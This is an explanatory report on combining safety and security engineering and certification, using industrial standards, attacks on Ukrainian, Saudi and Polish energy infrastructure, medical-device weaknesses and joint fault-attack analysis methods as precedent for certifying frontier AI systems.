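# Certifying AI systems for safety and security together: the precedent of smart grids and medical devices

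## What do safety, security and certification mean for a controlled machine?

Safety engineering tries to keep machines from hurting people, while security engineering tries to prevent interference with the machines. The two professions developed separately, with their own methods, standards and certificates. That separation no longer suits power grids, industrial plants and medical devices, because they are run by networked computers and an intruder can cause the same explosion or overdose as a worn part. Engineers in these fields have learned to coordinate the two kinds of work, which is called co-engineering. Some researchers now want the same for artificial intelligence, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) makes that case. Whether anyone should certify frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, against accidents and attacks together depends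 partly on what the older industries do. Their rules mostly call for separate safety and security analyses with a managed link between them.

### A valve and two computers

One machine can illustrate most of the terms. A vessel in a chemical plant holds gas under pressure, and a valve on the feed line lets more gas in. A controller, a small industrial computer, reads the pressure and opens or closes the valve to keep it steady. Next to it is an independent shutdown system with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve. This system may sit idle for years until the pressure passes a limit, when it closes the line. According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, such a system must act when the process deviates and avoid false activations.

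The general international standard for equipment of this kind is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its main definitions. Harm is physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the compressed gas. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare burst that kills can be a greater risk than a monthly leak that stings the eyes. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which allows for some risk. Engineers cannot calculate how much risk is tolerable. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), by the critical-software specialists Bloomfield and Rushby, treats this as a social and political matter.

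The shutdown system can fail in two ways. The shut-off valve may seize from corrosion, which is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict which valve will stick or when, but the rate over thousands of valves is steady enough to measure. Or a programmer may have entered the pressure limit in the wrong unit, which is a systematic failure. It affects every copy of the product and recurs whenever the same conditions arise, until someone changes the design or the procedures. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia adds less obvious triggers, such as an unforeseen combination of inputs or an operator's mistyped entry.

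"Close the feed line when the pressure passes the limit" is a safety function, a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a given hazard arises. IEC 61508 grades how dependably such a function must work on a scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand gives the bands:

| Level | Function needed once a year or less: average probability of failure when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
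|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

This example, with invented figures, shows how an engineer uses the middle column. Suppose the controller lets the pressure run away once in ten years, and the owner and the regulator will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. A burst happens only if the pressure runs away and the shutdown system fails, so its yearly frequency is 0.1 multiplied by the shutdown system's probability of failure. For that frequency to be at most 0.00005, the probability must be at most 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band.

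The arithmetic has two weaknesses. First, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows a manufacturer to claim the target figure if the product has met all the standard's requirements. A SIL on a computer-based product is therefore partly a measurement and partly a record of careful work. Second, the multiplication assumes that a runaway does not make the shutdown system more likely to fail. Engineers support this assumption by using separate sensors, wiring and logic, but it fails if an intruder can reach both computers, because the intruder can then cause the runaway and disable the shutdown system at the same time.

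### What an opponent changes

In security terms, that intruder is a threat, which means a person, group or event that could exploit a weakness. Examples include a dismissed contractor or a ransomware gang. A vulnerability is the weakness itself, such as a controller that accepts valve commands from any computer on the plant network. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can use the vulnerability, and it serves much of the purpose that probability serves in safety. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) lists the components of security risk as threats, the likelihood that they arise, vulnerabilities and consequences. On paper, this is close to the safety engineer's probability and severity.

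The likelihood of harm, though, depends on different things in safety and security. Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, imagines a system with one bad state from which harm inevitably follows. For safety, the frequency with which the running system enters that state gives the probability of harm. For security, Ladkin instead speaks of "chances", which depend on who knows of the vulnerability, starting from the case where nobody does. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the shutdown system's software, the danger to the plant rises even though nothing in the plant has changed.

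The nearest thing to a SIL on this side is the security level (SL), from the ISA/IEC 62443 family of standards for industrial control systems. Its grades describe an attacker. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview, sets them out:

- SL 1 protects against casual or coincidental violation.
- SL 2 protects against a deliberate attack by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation.
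- SL 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control.
- SL 4 keeps those means and skills but assumes extended resources and high motivation.

A plant can have three such levels for the same equipment. The target level comes from the risk assessment, the capability level is what a product can provide when properly installed and configured, and the achieved level is what engineers measure once the system is running. For example, a controller with an SL 3 capability will have a much lower achieved level if its factory password is still in place.

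SILs and SLs can't be converted into each other, although both run from 1 to 4. A SIL 3 shutdown function should fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. An SL 3 network should withstand a specialist attacker with moderate resources, which doesn't imply any failure rate. In a mailing-list post, *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, Ladkin (2016) complained about an article that treated the levels of an aviation scheme and a car scheme as equivalent, and insisted that a SIL is a reliability requirement on a safety function. The complaint applies more strongly to SILs and SLs, because an SL is based on the attacker's capability rather than on reliability.

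### Why there are two professions

Safety engineering is more than seventy years old, and for much of that time it dealt with hardware that wore out and people who made mistakes. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) describes users as making benign errors but not trying to disrupt the system. Once engineers had worked out the requirements for a given setting, keeping the system safe took less continuous effort than keeping it secure against attackers who kept changing their methods.

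An engineering guarantee normally has the form "if the surroundings behave like this, the system will behave like that". In security, according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), the surroundings include attackers who try to make the "if" false. For example, the shutdown system assumes that the number arriving on its input wire comes from the pressure sensor. Wear and weather will rarely produce a false but plausible reading, whereas an attacker may do so routinely.

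*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* states the difference mathematically. Write L(d, x) for the loss when design d meets circumstance x. Work on accidents usually looks for the design with the smallest average loss over the circumstances that nature supplies:

$$\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_x[L(d,x)]$$

Security looks for the design with the smallest loss when an opponent chooses the circumstance from the set A of things an attacker can do:

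$$\min_d \; \max_{x \in A} L(d,x)$$

Suppose that one sequence of sensor readings in a billion freezes the shutdown logic. This flaw barely affects the machine's average performance, but security depends on the worst case, because an attacker will send that sequence. Past data also help less in security because attackers change their methods and look for the weakest link.

This contrast is somewhat too simple. Safety engineers also plan for worst cases, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of designing a nuclear plant around the largest credible tsunami. ISA includes likelihood in its account of security risk. Systematic failures make the distinction even less clear, because a rare input that triggers a design error can occur by chance or be supplied by someone who knows it. The most reliable difference between the two fields is who or what determines the circumstances.

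The safety and security professions developed different habits because they face different opponents. Johnson and Kelly's *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes a safety profession that values openness and assumes a benevolent operator, and a security profession that accepts hiding information as a legitimate control. It adds that the two communities often sit in physically separate places within organisations. These divisions mattered little while control systems ran on their makers' own technology. ISAGCA reports that over the past two decades plants moved to commercial products such as Windows and internet networking and connected their control systems to the rest of the business, while attackers gained skill and resources.

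For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. The burst vessel belongs under safety, and the contractor who rewrites the controller's program belongs under security. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that an attack can end in harm to the environment, as it does if the new program bursts the vessel. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the single Chinese word that covers both ideas, says the contrast captures the direction of harm but is not a complete definition. Zhao adds that a remote diagnostic link or an emergency maintenance password, though included for safety, gives an attacker another way in.

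Usage outside these fields is looser. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably between contexts. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people in AI use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms. Here, safety keeps the IEC meaning, and security means protection against deliberate or unauthorised interference.

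### Who checks, and what they attest

People use "certified" loosely for several activities that different parties carry out. The simplest is testing, in which someone operates the equipment and observes the result. The manufacturer tests the shutdown logic before sale. Later, the plant's technicians run proof tests to reveal hidden faults such as the seized valve. For security, specialists may run a penetration test, attacking the system with the owner's consent.

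Auditors examine records and working practice to check such things as whether the company analysed the hazards and whether anyone reviewed the software. They can be the company's own staff or an outside firm, but their independence matters a good deal. The first edition of IEC 61508 already set minimum levels of independence for those who assess functional safety.

In certification, a body attests that a product, process or site meets a named standard. The organisation that wrote the standard need not be involved; IEC, for example, leaves certification to independent bodies. A certificate's scope can be narrow. ISASecure, a certification scheme for the 62443 standards, has separate programmes for a supplier's development process, for components and for whole control systems. Its programme for operating sites was still under development in June 2025. A buyer of a certified controller therefore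 learns something about its capability level, but not what level the plant will achieve.

Regulatory authorisation is a public authority's legally binding decision that a machine may go into use. The US Federal Aviation Administration confusingly calls this certification. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the agency certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings, not in its code. They recommend basing such decisions on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. A reviewer challenges the case by raising defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The developer must answer them before the claim is accepted.

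### Three ways of joining the two concerns

In a merged analysis, engineers put faults and attacks into one model. For example, they would list a seized spindle and a forged pressure reading under "shut-off valve stays open" and trace both to the same burst.

In linked analyses, the safety and security teams work separately and exchange findings at set points. The safety team tells the security team which valve commands can burst the vessel, and the security team reports which of those commands an outsider could send. Johnson and Kelly argue for this arrangement. Zhao, who discusses their work, holds that joint analysis requires separating safety from security before studying how they interact. A security finding can serve as a defeater, an objection that defeats a claim in a safety case. In one of Zhao's examples, a safety case for a self-driving car claims that every known hazard has a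 remedy, and a security engineer objects that an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and alter a perception threshold.

Approval is a single decision when one authority can refuse the machine on safety or security grounds, whatever kind of analysis was done. Joint certification is a single decision in which one body attests to safety and security together.

A regime can have any of these without the others. A company may build a merged model for its own use, then apply to one body for a SIL certificate and to another for an SL certificate. The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate, accompanying security risk assessment, but the same reviewer can examine both. A regulator could even require a single decision when the two teams behind it never spoke, and the approval would then reflect very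 little shared knowledge.

*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) sets out to separate safety and security requirements, and their certification processes, as far as possible. Security software needs frequent updates, and separation could avoid reopening a railway's safety approval for each one. In a mailing-list discussion of *IEC TR 63069*, an IEC technical report, Ladkin objected to complete separation because safety and cybersecurity are both global characteristics of a system. In the plant with the valve, for example, the security team cannot know which command to protect first unless it knows which one bursts the vessel.

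## How does a cyberattack become a physical hazard?

The arithmetic from the valve example extends to a whole plant if engineers add up one such product for each event that could lead to an accident. If event *i* happens λᵢ times a year and the safety function against it fails with probability pᵢ, the expected number of accidents per year is roughly

$$F = \sum_i \lambda_i \, p_i$$

An intruder can add a term to this sum, raise one of the λs, or raise one of the ps. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter on how two functional safety standards treat security, describes the same three routes in words, using the example of a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat.

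### Three routes through one reactor

An intruder who controls the feed of a normally running reactor can create a hazard by letting in more reactants than the process calls for. The reaction speeds up and the temperature climbs to a dangerous level. The engineers may never have listed this event, for instance because no single fault could open two feed valves at once. In that case the sum leaves it out, and the plant may have no safety function against it.

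An intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent. Suppose engineers expect from experience that the reactor will overheat no more than once a year, and the intruder makes it overheat every day. According to the chapter, daily overheating may shorten the life of the vessel and its materials enough to invalidate the safety analysis. Accidents also become more frequent. If the shutdown function fails once in 2,000 demands, as in the earlier valve example, overheating once a year leads to an accident about once in 2,000 years, while overheating daily leads to one about every five and a half years. The function's SIL no longer applies either, because engineers graded the function for use once a year or less.

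Finally, the intruder can disable the safety function. In the reactor, this function reads the temperature sensors, shuts off the inflow and opens vents to let the contents expand into a larger space. An intruder could block the sensor readings, or change the program so that it shuts off the inflow but leaves the vents closed. The function's probability of failure then rises from one in 2,000 to certainty, but the reactor runs normally until it next overheats. That may be months later, and the overheating may have nothing to do with the attack.

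If an intruder combines these routes, the yearly frequencies mean very little, because the intruder chooses the day.

### The Ukrainian grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor watched their cursors move by themselves and open the circuit breakers at their substations. Intruders also opened breakers at two other distributors at about the same time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the attack, which draws on public sources, puts the total at more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers without power. The intruders probably first got in through deceptive emails, as early as May 2014.

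This attack created a hazard even though no line had failed. The intruders used stolen credentials to send routine operator commands through the companies' own control systems.

The attackers also sabotaged the repair. They disabled the devices that carried commands from the control centres to the breakers, wiped computers, blocked one company's call centre for three hours, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Engineers restored electricity within six hours by going to the substations and working the equipment by hand. More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. The three routes don't capture this part of the attack well because they describe how an accident happens, whereas sabotaging the repair makes the accident more severe by prolonging its consequences.

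Much of what outsiders know about that day comes from interviews. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not independently review the technical evidence, but the interviewees' accounts supported one another.

The second attack hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cutting power in the city and the surrounding region for a little over an hour. It was the smaller event by those measures, but the attackers seem to have planned something worse. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they set out to cut power to the transmission equipment, leave the operators unable to see or control it, and then disable four protective relays.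 A protective relay detects an electrical fault and disconnects the line before the current does damage, a role similar to that of the reactor's shutdown function. If operators had then restored power by hand, without working relays or a clear view of the substation, they could have damaged their own equipment.

Dragos, an industrial security company, infers from the order of the steps that the most likely purpose was physical destruction. If the inference is right, the attackers created one hazard in order to exploit a second, which depended on disabling a safety function. Dragos reports that the attempt on the relays failed.

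Idaho National Laboratory also describes floods of commands in the 2016 attack that could have caused excessive wear on equipment, which would make a hazard more frequent. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is a better example of this route because it seems to have worked. It altered the code that controlled centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and repeatedly drove them outside their normal speeds. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites public reporting that it damaged the Iranian programme.

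### A refinery's shutdown system, 2017

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, safety controllers halted a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News, an energy news service, reported that the engineers on shift saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The controllers were the refinery's equivalent of the independent shutdown system in the valve example. Investigators found that intruders had infected them with malware that researchers later named Triton. Jeffries and colleagues call this the first publicly reported case of malware aimed at this kind of system. They also say that nobody has confidently identified the victim, though E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) both name the Petro Rabigh complex.

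The attackers were apparently trying to disable the safety function. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges, though no court has tested the claim, that the conspirators designed Triton so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

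Instead, the safety function acted when there was no danger. The controllers have redundant processors and check that the program on each one matches. After the attackers' changes, the check failed and the controllers shut the plant down, as they should when their program is no longer reliable. Engineers use redundant processors mainly to catch faulty hardware, so in this case a defence against accidents caught an attack. That was lucky, and the next attackers may avoid triggering the check. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have confirmed the malware's capability in test environments.

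The refinery lost ten days of operation and about $938,000 in revenue but suffered no physical damage. Julian Gutmanis, who led the early investigation according to E&E News's sources, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. It isn't clear that the attackers wanted this. Sources told E&E News that the attackers probably meant to stay hidden and wait, and that the shutdown exposed them by accident.

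The case also shows how an attack could violate the assumption behind the safety arithmetic, that whatever upsets the process does not also weaken the protection. Jeffries and colleagues found that the refinery had not properly separated its safety network from the rest, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only those controllers that staff had left in programming mode. Investigators concluded that the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system. They could therefore both cause a dangerous upset and remove the protection against it.

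The August shutdown was the second. On 2 June, one safety controller had tripped and stopped the refinery. Engineers from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the controller and diagnosed a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week, and the attackers remained in its network for another two months.

### Polish wind, solar and heat plants, 2025

A similar misdiagnosis nearly hid part of the most recent attack. On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, intruders attacked Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two combined heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers all of these targets except the smaller heat and power plant.

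At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid operators lost communication with the sites and remote control of them, but the farms kept generating. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays, which the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to do in Ukraine. The relays serve a safety function, so the next electrical fault would have been dangerous without them.

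The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been exploring its network for months, and on 29 December they tried to erase the data on its computers. The plant's security software detected and blocked the malware, and customers did not lose heat.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, went further. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then changed the passwords to lock staff out. The turbine and water treatment system shut down at about seven in the morning. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

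Here the attackers created a hazard by stopping a machine. A long stoppage at a heating plant is dangerous during a cold snap, whereas a refinery is usually safest when stopped, and its safety function exists to stop it. Engineers therefore can't assume that an attack that only switches things off is harmless.

The attackers also got in by a route that a hazard analysis of the plant would probably have missed. They came from a compromised wind farm, over a private mobile data network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator. The network let any connected device contact any other, and the controller at the heat plant's end still had its factory password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this kind of route, and its survey found that the same network configuration was common in Poland.

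Maintenance was under way that morning, so plant staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made an error, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew that other attacks had taken place the same day. The investigation took more than three months.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* cites a senior minister's claim that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's account doesn't support this. The attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation at the farms, but analyses showed that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The threat to heating seems more serious, since one plant did stop and the other depended on its security software working.

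### Medical devices and hospitals

In medicine, it is important to distinguish between demonstrated weaknesses, attacks that have disrupted care, and injuries that investigators have confirmed. The best-known device cases are all demonstrated weaknesses.

In August 2017 the manufacturer Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to update their built-in software (firmware). Someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have created a hazard by changing the heart's pacing, or disabled the device by draining its battery. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled some of its older insulin pumps because someone nearby could have changed their settings to deliver too much or too little insulin. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and CISA warned hospitals that an outsider could remotely take over bedside monitors from the Chinese company Contec. Nurses rely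 on monitors to learn that a patient is deteriorating, so a false reading has the same effect as a disabled safety function. When it issued each of these notices, the FDA knew of no patient harmed through the weakness.

Cyberattacks have disrupted hospital care many times, usually without targeting a particular medical device. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), notes that cyber incidents have disabled both devices and hospital networks in the United States and elsewhere. One of its examples is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017 and encrypted files so that the attackers could demand payment to release them. The FDA identifies the hazard in such cases as delayed diagnosis or treatment. These cases differ from the reactor example because no machine does anything violent. Patients are already in danger from their illnesses,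 and the attack takes away the service that protects them.

Harm from delay is hard to prove. The FDA also cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. One woman died after her ambulance had to take her to another city, but prosecutors investigated and concluded that the delay had not caused her death. The evidence is firmer in a London case, in which a patient died during a 2024 ransomware attack on the pathology supplier of King's College Hospital. The hospital announced in June 2025 that an investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

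### How often and how badly

Attacks with physical effects seem to be rare, though nobody has a reliable count. Jeffries and colleagues describe Triton as one of the few publicly reported cases of control-system malware designed to do physical damage. The attacks on grids and plants described here caused no confirmed injuries. The longest power cut lasted about six hours and the longest plant stoppage ten days. Stuxnet is the clearest case of damage to heavy machinery. Accidents have done far more harm. E&E News compares the Saudi refinery with BP's refinery in Texas City, where an accidental explosion killed 15 people in 2005.

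This short list cannot serve as a failure rate. The worst outcomes were avoided partly because attackers made errors, as with the Ukrainian relays and the Saudi safety controllers. Safety engineers learn from near misses, but they normally assume that the cause will stay the same, and these attackers can correct their errors. Jeffries and colleagues expect Triton's makers to be investing in a more successful attempt. However, some intruders may value access more than destruction, and may never intend to use that access or may keep it for a war.

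The list is also probably incomplete. In both Saudi Arabia and Poland, competent engineers mistook the effects of an attack for an ordinary fault. The Saudi mistake was discovered only because the attackers tripped the controllers again, and the Polish one only because CERT Polska happened to be investigating other attacks on the same day. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and Jeffries and colleagues suspect that non-disclosure agreements explain why so little is known about the refinery's response. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The reporting duties in European Union law are narrower, according to The Record. Until more companies report unexplained failures, some attacks will continue to be recorded as worn parts or contractors' mistakes.

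## How can engineers analyse faults and attacks together?

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a controller runs the motor, and a separate limiter cuts the power if the rate passes a ceiling. The patient receives an overdose only if the controller commands too high a rate and the limiter fails to act. To put invented figures on this, say that 1 controller in 10,000 develops such a fault each year, and that the limiter fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it should act. If the two failures are independent, the yearly frequency of over-delivery per pump is

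$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

or 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose that the controller and the limiter both take their settings from the hospital's maintenance software, and that one staff credential gives access to both. Someone who steals it can raise both the rate and its limit in the same session. If this happens to a pump c times a year, the total is roughly 10⁻⁷ + c, and the original figure holds only if c is much smaller than 10⁻⁷.

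| Assumed compromises per pump per year | Over-deliveries per pump per year | Compared with faults alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.1 in 10 million | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 2 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 11 in 10 million | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 10,000 times |

These attack rates are hypothetical scenarios rather than estimates of how often attacks happen. The last row shows that if hospitals lost control of 1 pump in 1,000 each year, the fault calculation would be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

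Engineers can also use the sum to see which repairs would help. A limiter ten times as reliable would shrink the first term to 10⁻⁸ but leave c unchanged. A limiter with a fixed mechanical ceiling would reduce the risk much more, because it would stop 999 in 1,000 of the overdoses the intruder commanded. In the worst scenario in the table, it would cut the risk by a factor of about 900.

A safety team might never consider the credential, because nothing in the pump has broken, while a security team might find it but rate it as just one of hundreds of maintenance passwords. Methods for analysing faults and attacks together differ mainly in how likely they are to combine what the two teams know, and in how they use the numbers.

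### Failure tables

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1950s, engineers split a machine into components, list the ways each can fail, and trace each failure's effect on the whole machine. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues extended the method to attacks and called the result failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA).

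FMVEA's entries for attacks mirror those for failures. It records a cause for each failure, and for each attack it records a vulnerability and the threat agent, such as a criminal or an insider, who exploits it. It also adds threat modes to a component's failure modes, taking them from a security checklist called STRIDE. The six items on the checklist are posing as someone else, tampering with data, denying one's actions, reading restricted information, blocking a service, and gaining unauthorised privileges.

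Analysts need a list of the system's functions, the devices that perform them and the connections between devices. They take one device at a time, write down its failure and threat modes, work out how each would affect the system, and rate the severity. Then they look for causes and judge the likelihood. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes the last step as multiplying severity by likelihood, which gives each failure or threat mode a risk number.

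For hardware faults, the likelihood can come from failure records. For attacks, Schmittner and colleagues add four ratings, each from 1 to 3: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily an outsider can reach the system, and how familiar its components are. Part of the table for the pump might look like this:

| Component | What goes wrong | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A fault makes it command too high a rate | 1 in 10,000 a year |
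| Controller | An intruder with the credential raises the rate | 7 on a scale from 4 to 12 |
| Limiter | A fault stops it from cutting the power | 1 in 1,000 when it should act |
| Limiter | An intruder with the credential lifts the ceiling | 7 on a scale from 4 to 12 |

The 7 is the sum of the scores for an opportunistic attacker (1), medium capabilities (2), a private network (2) and commercially available equipment (2). Nobody can tell from the table whether a 7 is more or less frequent than 1 in 10,000. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that their scale isn't calibrated against failure probabilities. They looked for data in an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which set up decoy industrial systems on the internet and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. However, they advise treating such results cautiously and not using them as numbers in a calculation.

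Adding the ratings also gives a standard device with no network connection a score of 10 if a highly capable attacker has chosen it as a main target, well above the networked pump's 7. That may be right for a site like the Iranian centrifuge plant, but for most equipment the lack of a connection should count for more than one rating out of four.

FMVEA inherits its other weakness from FMEA. Analysts go through the devices one by one, so the stolen credential appears in two rows, and nothing in the table connects them. A careful reader may notice the repetition, but the risk numbers won't show it, because each row describes a single device and the danger comes from the two combined.

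### Trees that mix faults and attacks

A fault tree starts from the accident and works down through its causes. At an AND gate, every cause below must occur for the event above to happen, and at an OR gate one is enough. The branches end in basic events, such as a seized valve, and engineers can assign probabilities to these. Fault trees date from the early 1960s. Security specialists borrowed the form in the 1990s for attack trees, in which the basic events are steps an attacker takes.

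Analysts can easily combine the two kinds of tree by attaching an attack tree beneath each event in the fault tree that an attacker could cause. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. The drone may have a damaged rotor, or its flight path may be out of control. A miscalculation or lost messages can cause the loss of control, and an attacker can cause the message loss by flooding the communication link.

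For the pump, the combined tree has an OR gate at the top. One branch is an AND gate over the controller fault and the limiter fault, and the other is the stolen credential. Software can list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the accident. Here they are {controller fault, limiter fault} and {stolen credential}. A set with one member is a single point of failure, so the analysts can see that a stolen credential alone defeats both of the pump's barriers, without guessing how often thieves steal credentials.

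Numbers are harder to combine, because engineers can calculate the same gate differently in fault trees and attack trees. Suppose an attacker has two ways in, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. A safety engineer who treats them as independent events calculates the chance that at least one occurs, which is 0.65. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that attack trees normally use the maximum, 0.5, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the better route. Some methods keep the measures separate. An extended fault tree from 2013 gives a combination of faults a probability, a combination of attacks a rating, and a mixed combination both.

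*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) separates the measures for faults and attacks in a more informative way. It assigns each fault a probability, and each attack step the money, time or other resources the attacker needs. The output is a Pareto front, a list of the attacker's best options in which a higher chance of success always requires more resources.

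In a small example, a system has two components, and disabling either one shuts the system down. Each component has a fault with probability 0.5, and an attacker can disable only a faulty component, by spending 10 on an attack. An attacker who must commit before seeing any faults can spend 10 to attack one component and succeed with probability 0.5, or spend 20 to attack both and succeed with probability 0.75. An attacker who sees the faults first can wait and attack one faulty component if there is one. This also succeeds with probability 0.75, but the attacker spends at most 10, and 7.5 on average, because a quarter of the time neither component is faulty and the attacker spends nothing.

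In the pump example, suppose the hospital has fitted the fixed mechanical ceiling, so an intruder can harm a patient only through a pump whose limiter has already failed. An intruder who picks a pump at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. But if the maintenance software displays the results of each limiter's self-test, an intruder with enough time can search a fleet of 1,000 pumps and will on average find one failed limiter. Multiplying probabilities can therefore also mislead because it assumes that the fault and the attack coincide by chance, when an intruder can look for the fault.

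Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method is attractive because it does not need an attack rate. This also limits the method, because analysts learn what an attack would cost but still have to judge whether anyone would spend that much on it.

Mixed trees also assume, as fault trees do, that all basic events are statistically independent. An analyst might draw the credential twice, as "intruder raises the rate" under the controller and "intruder lifts the ceiling" under the limiter, and give each a probability of 1 in 1,000. The software would multiply across the AND gate and report a yearly over-delivery risk of about 2 in a million, when the true figure on those assumptions is 1 in 1,000. The result would be more than 400 times too low, even though the tree includes both the fault and the attack. The analyst can avoid this error by drawing the credential once, as a cause that both branches share, but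 only if they know it is shared. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, in which Johnson and Kelly first outlined their alternative, lists difficulty in modelling dependency among the main limits of these trees.

Kolb and colleagues raise a different problem with attaching an attack tree to a fault tree. The combined tree treats the accident at the top as the attacker's goal, but attackers often want something else, such as a ransom or stolen data, and may cause a machinery failure only as a step towards it.

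### Control loops

An accident can happen while every component works as its designer intended. For instance, a nurse's order for one patient may reach another patient's pump, and that pump may carry it out exactly as sent. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers such cases by treating accidents as failures of control. In 2013, Young and Leveson published STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to deliberate interference.

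Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given when it should not be, given too early, too late or out of order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. They then look for possible causes of each dangerous case, which in STPA-Sec include forged commands and falsified feedback as well as faults and mistakes. The result is a list of constraints that the design must enforce.

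For the pump, the commands include "set the rate", "set the ceiling" and "stop". The diagram would show the maintenance software above both the controller and the limiter, because it sends settings to both. An analyst who asks how a high rate and a high ceiling could occur together has a good chance of noticing this shared path, whereas a tree includes the credential only if someone has already thought of it. The resulting constraint might be that no single account may change both settings.

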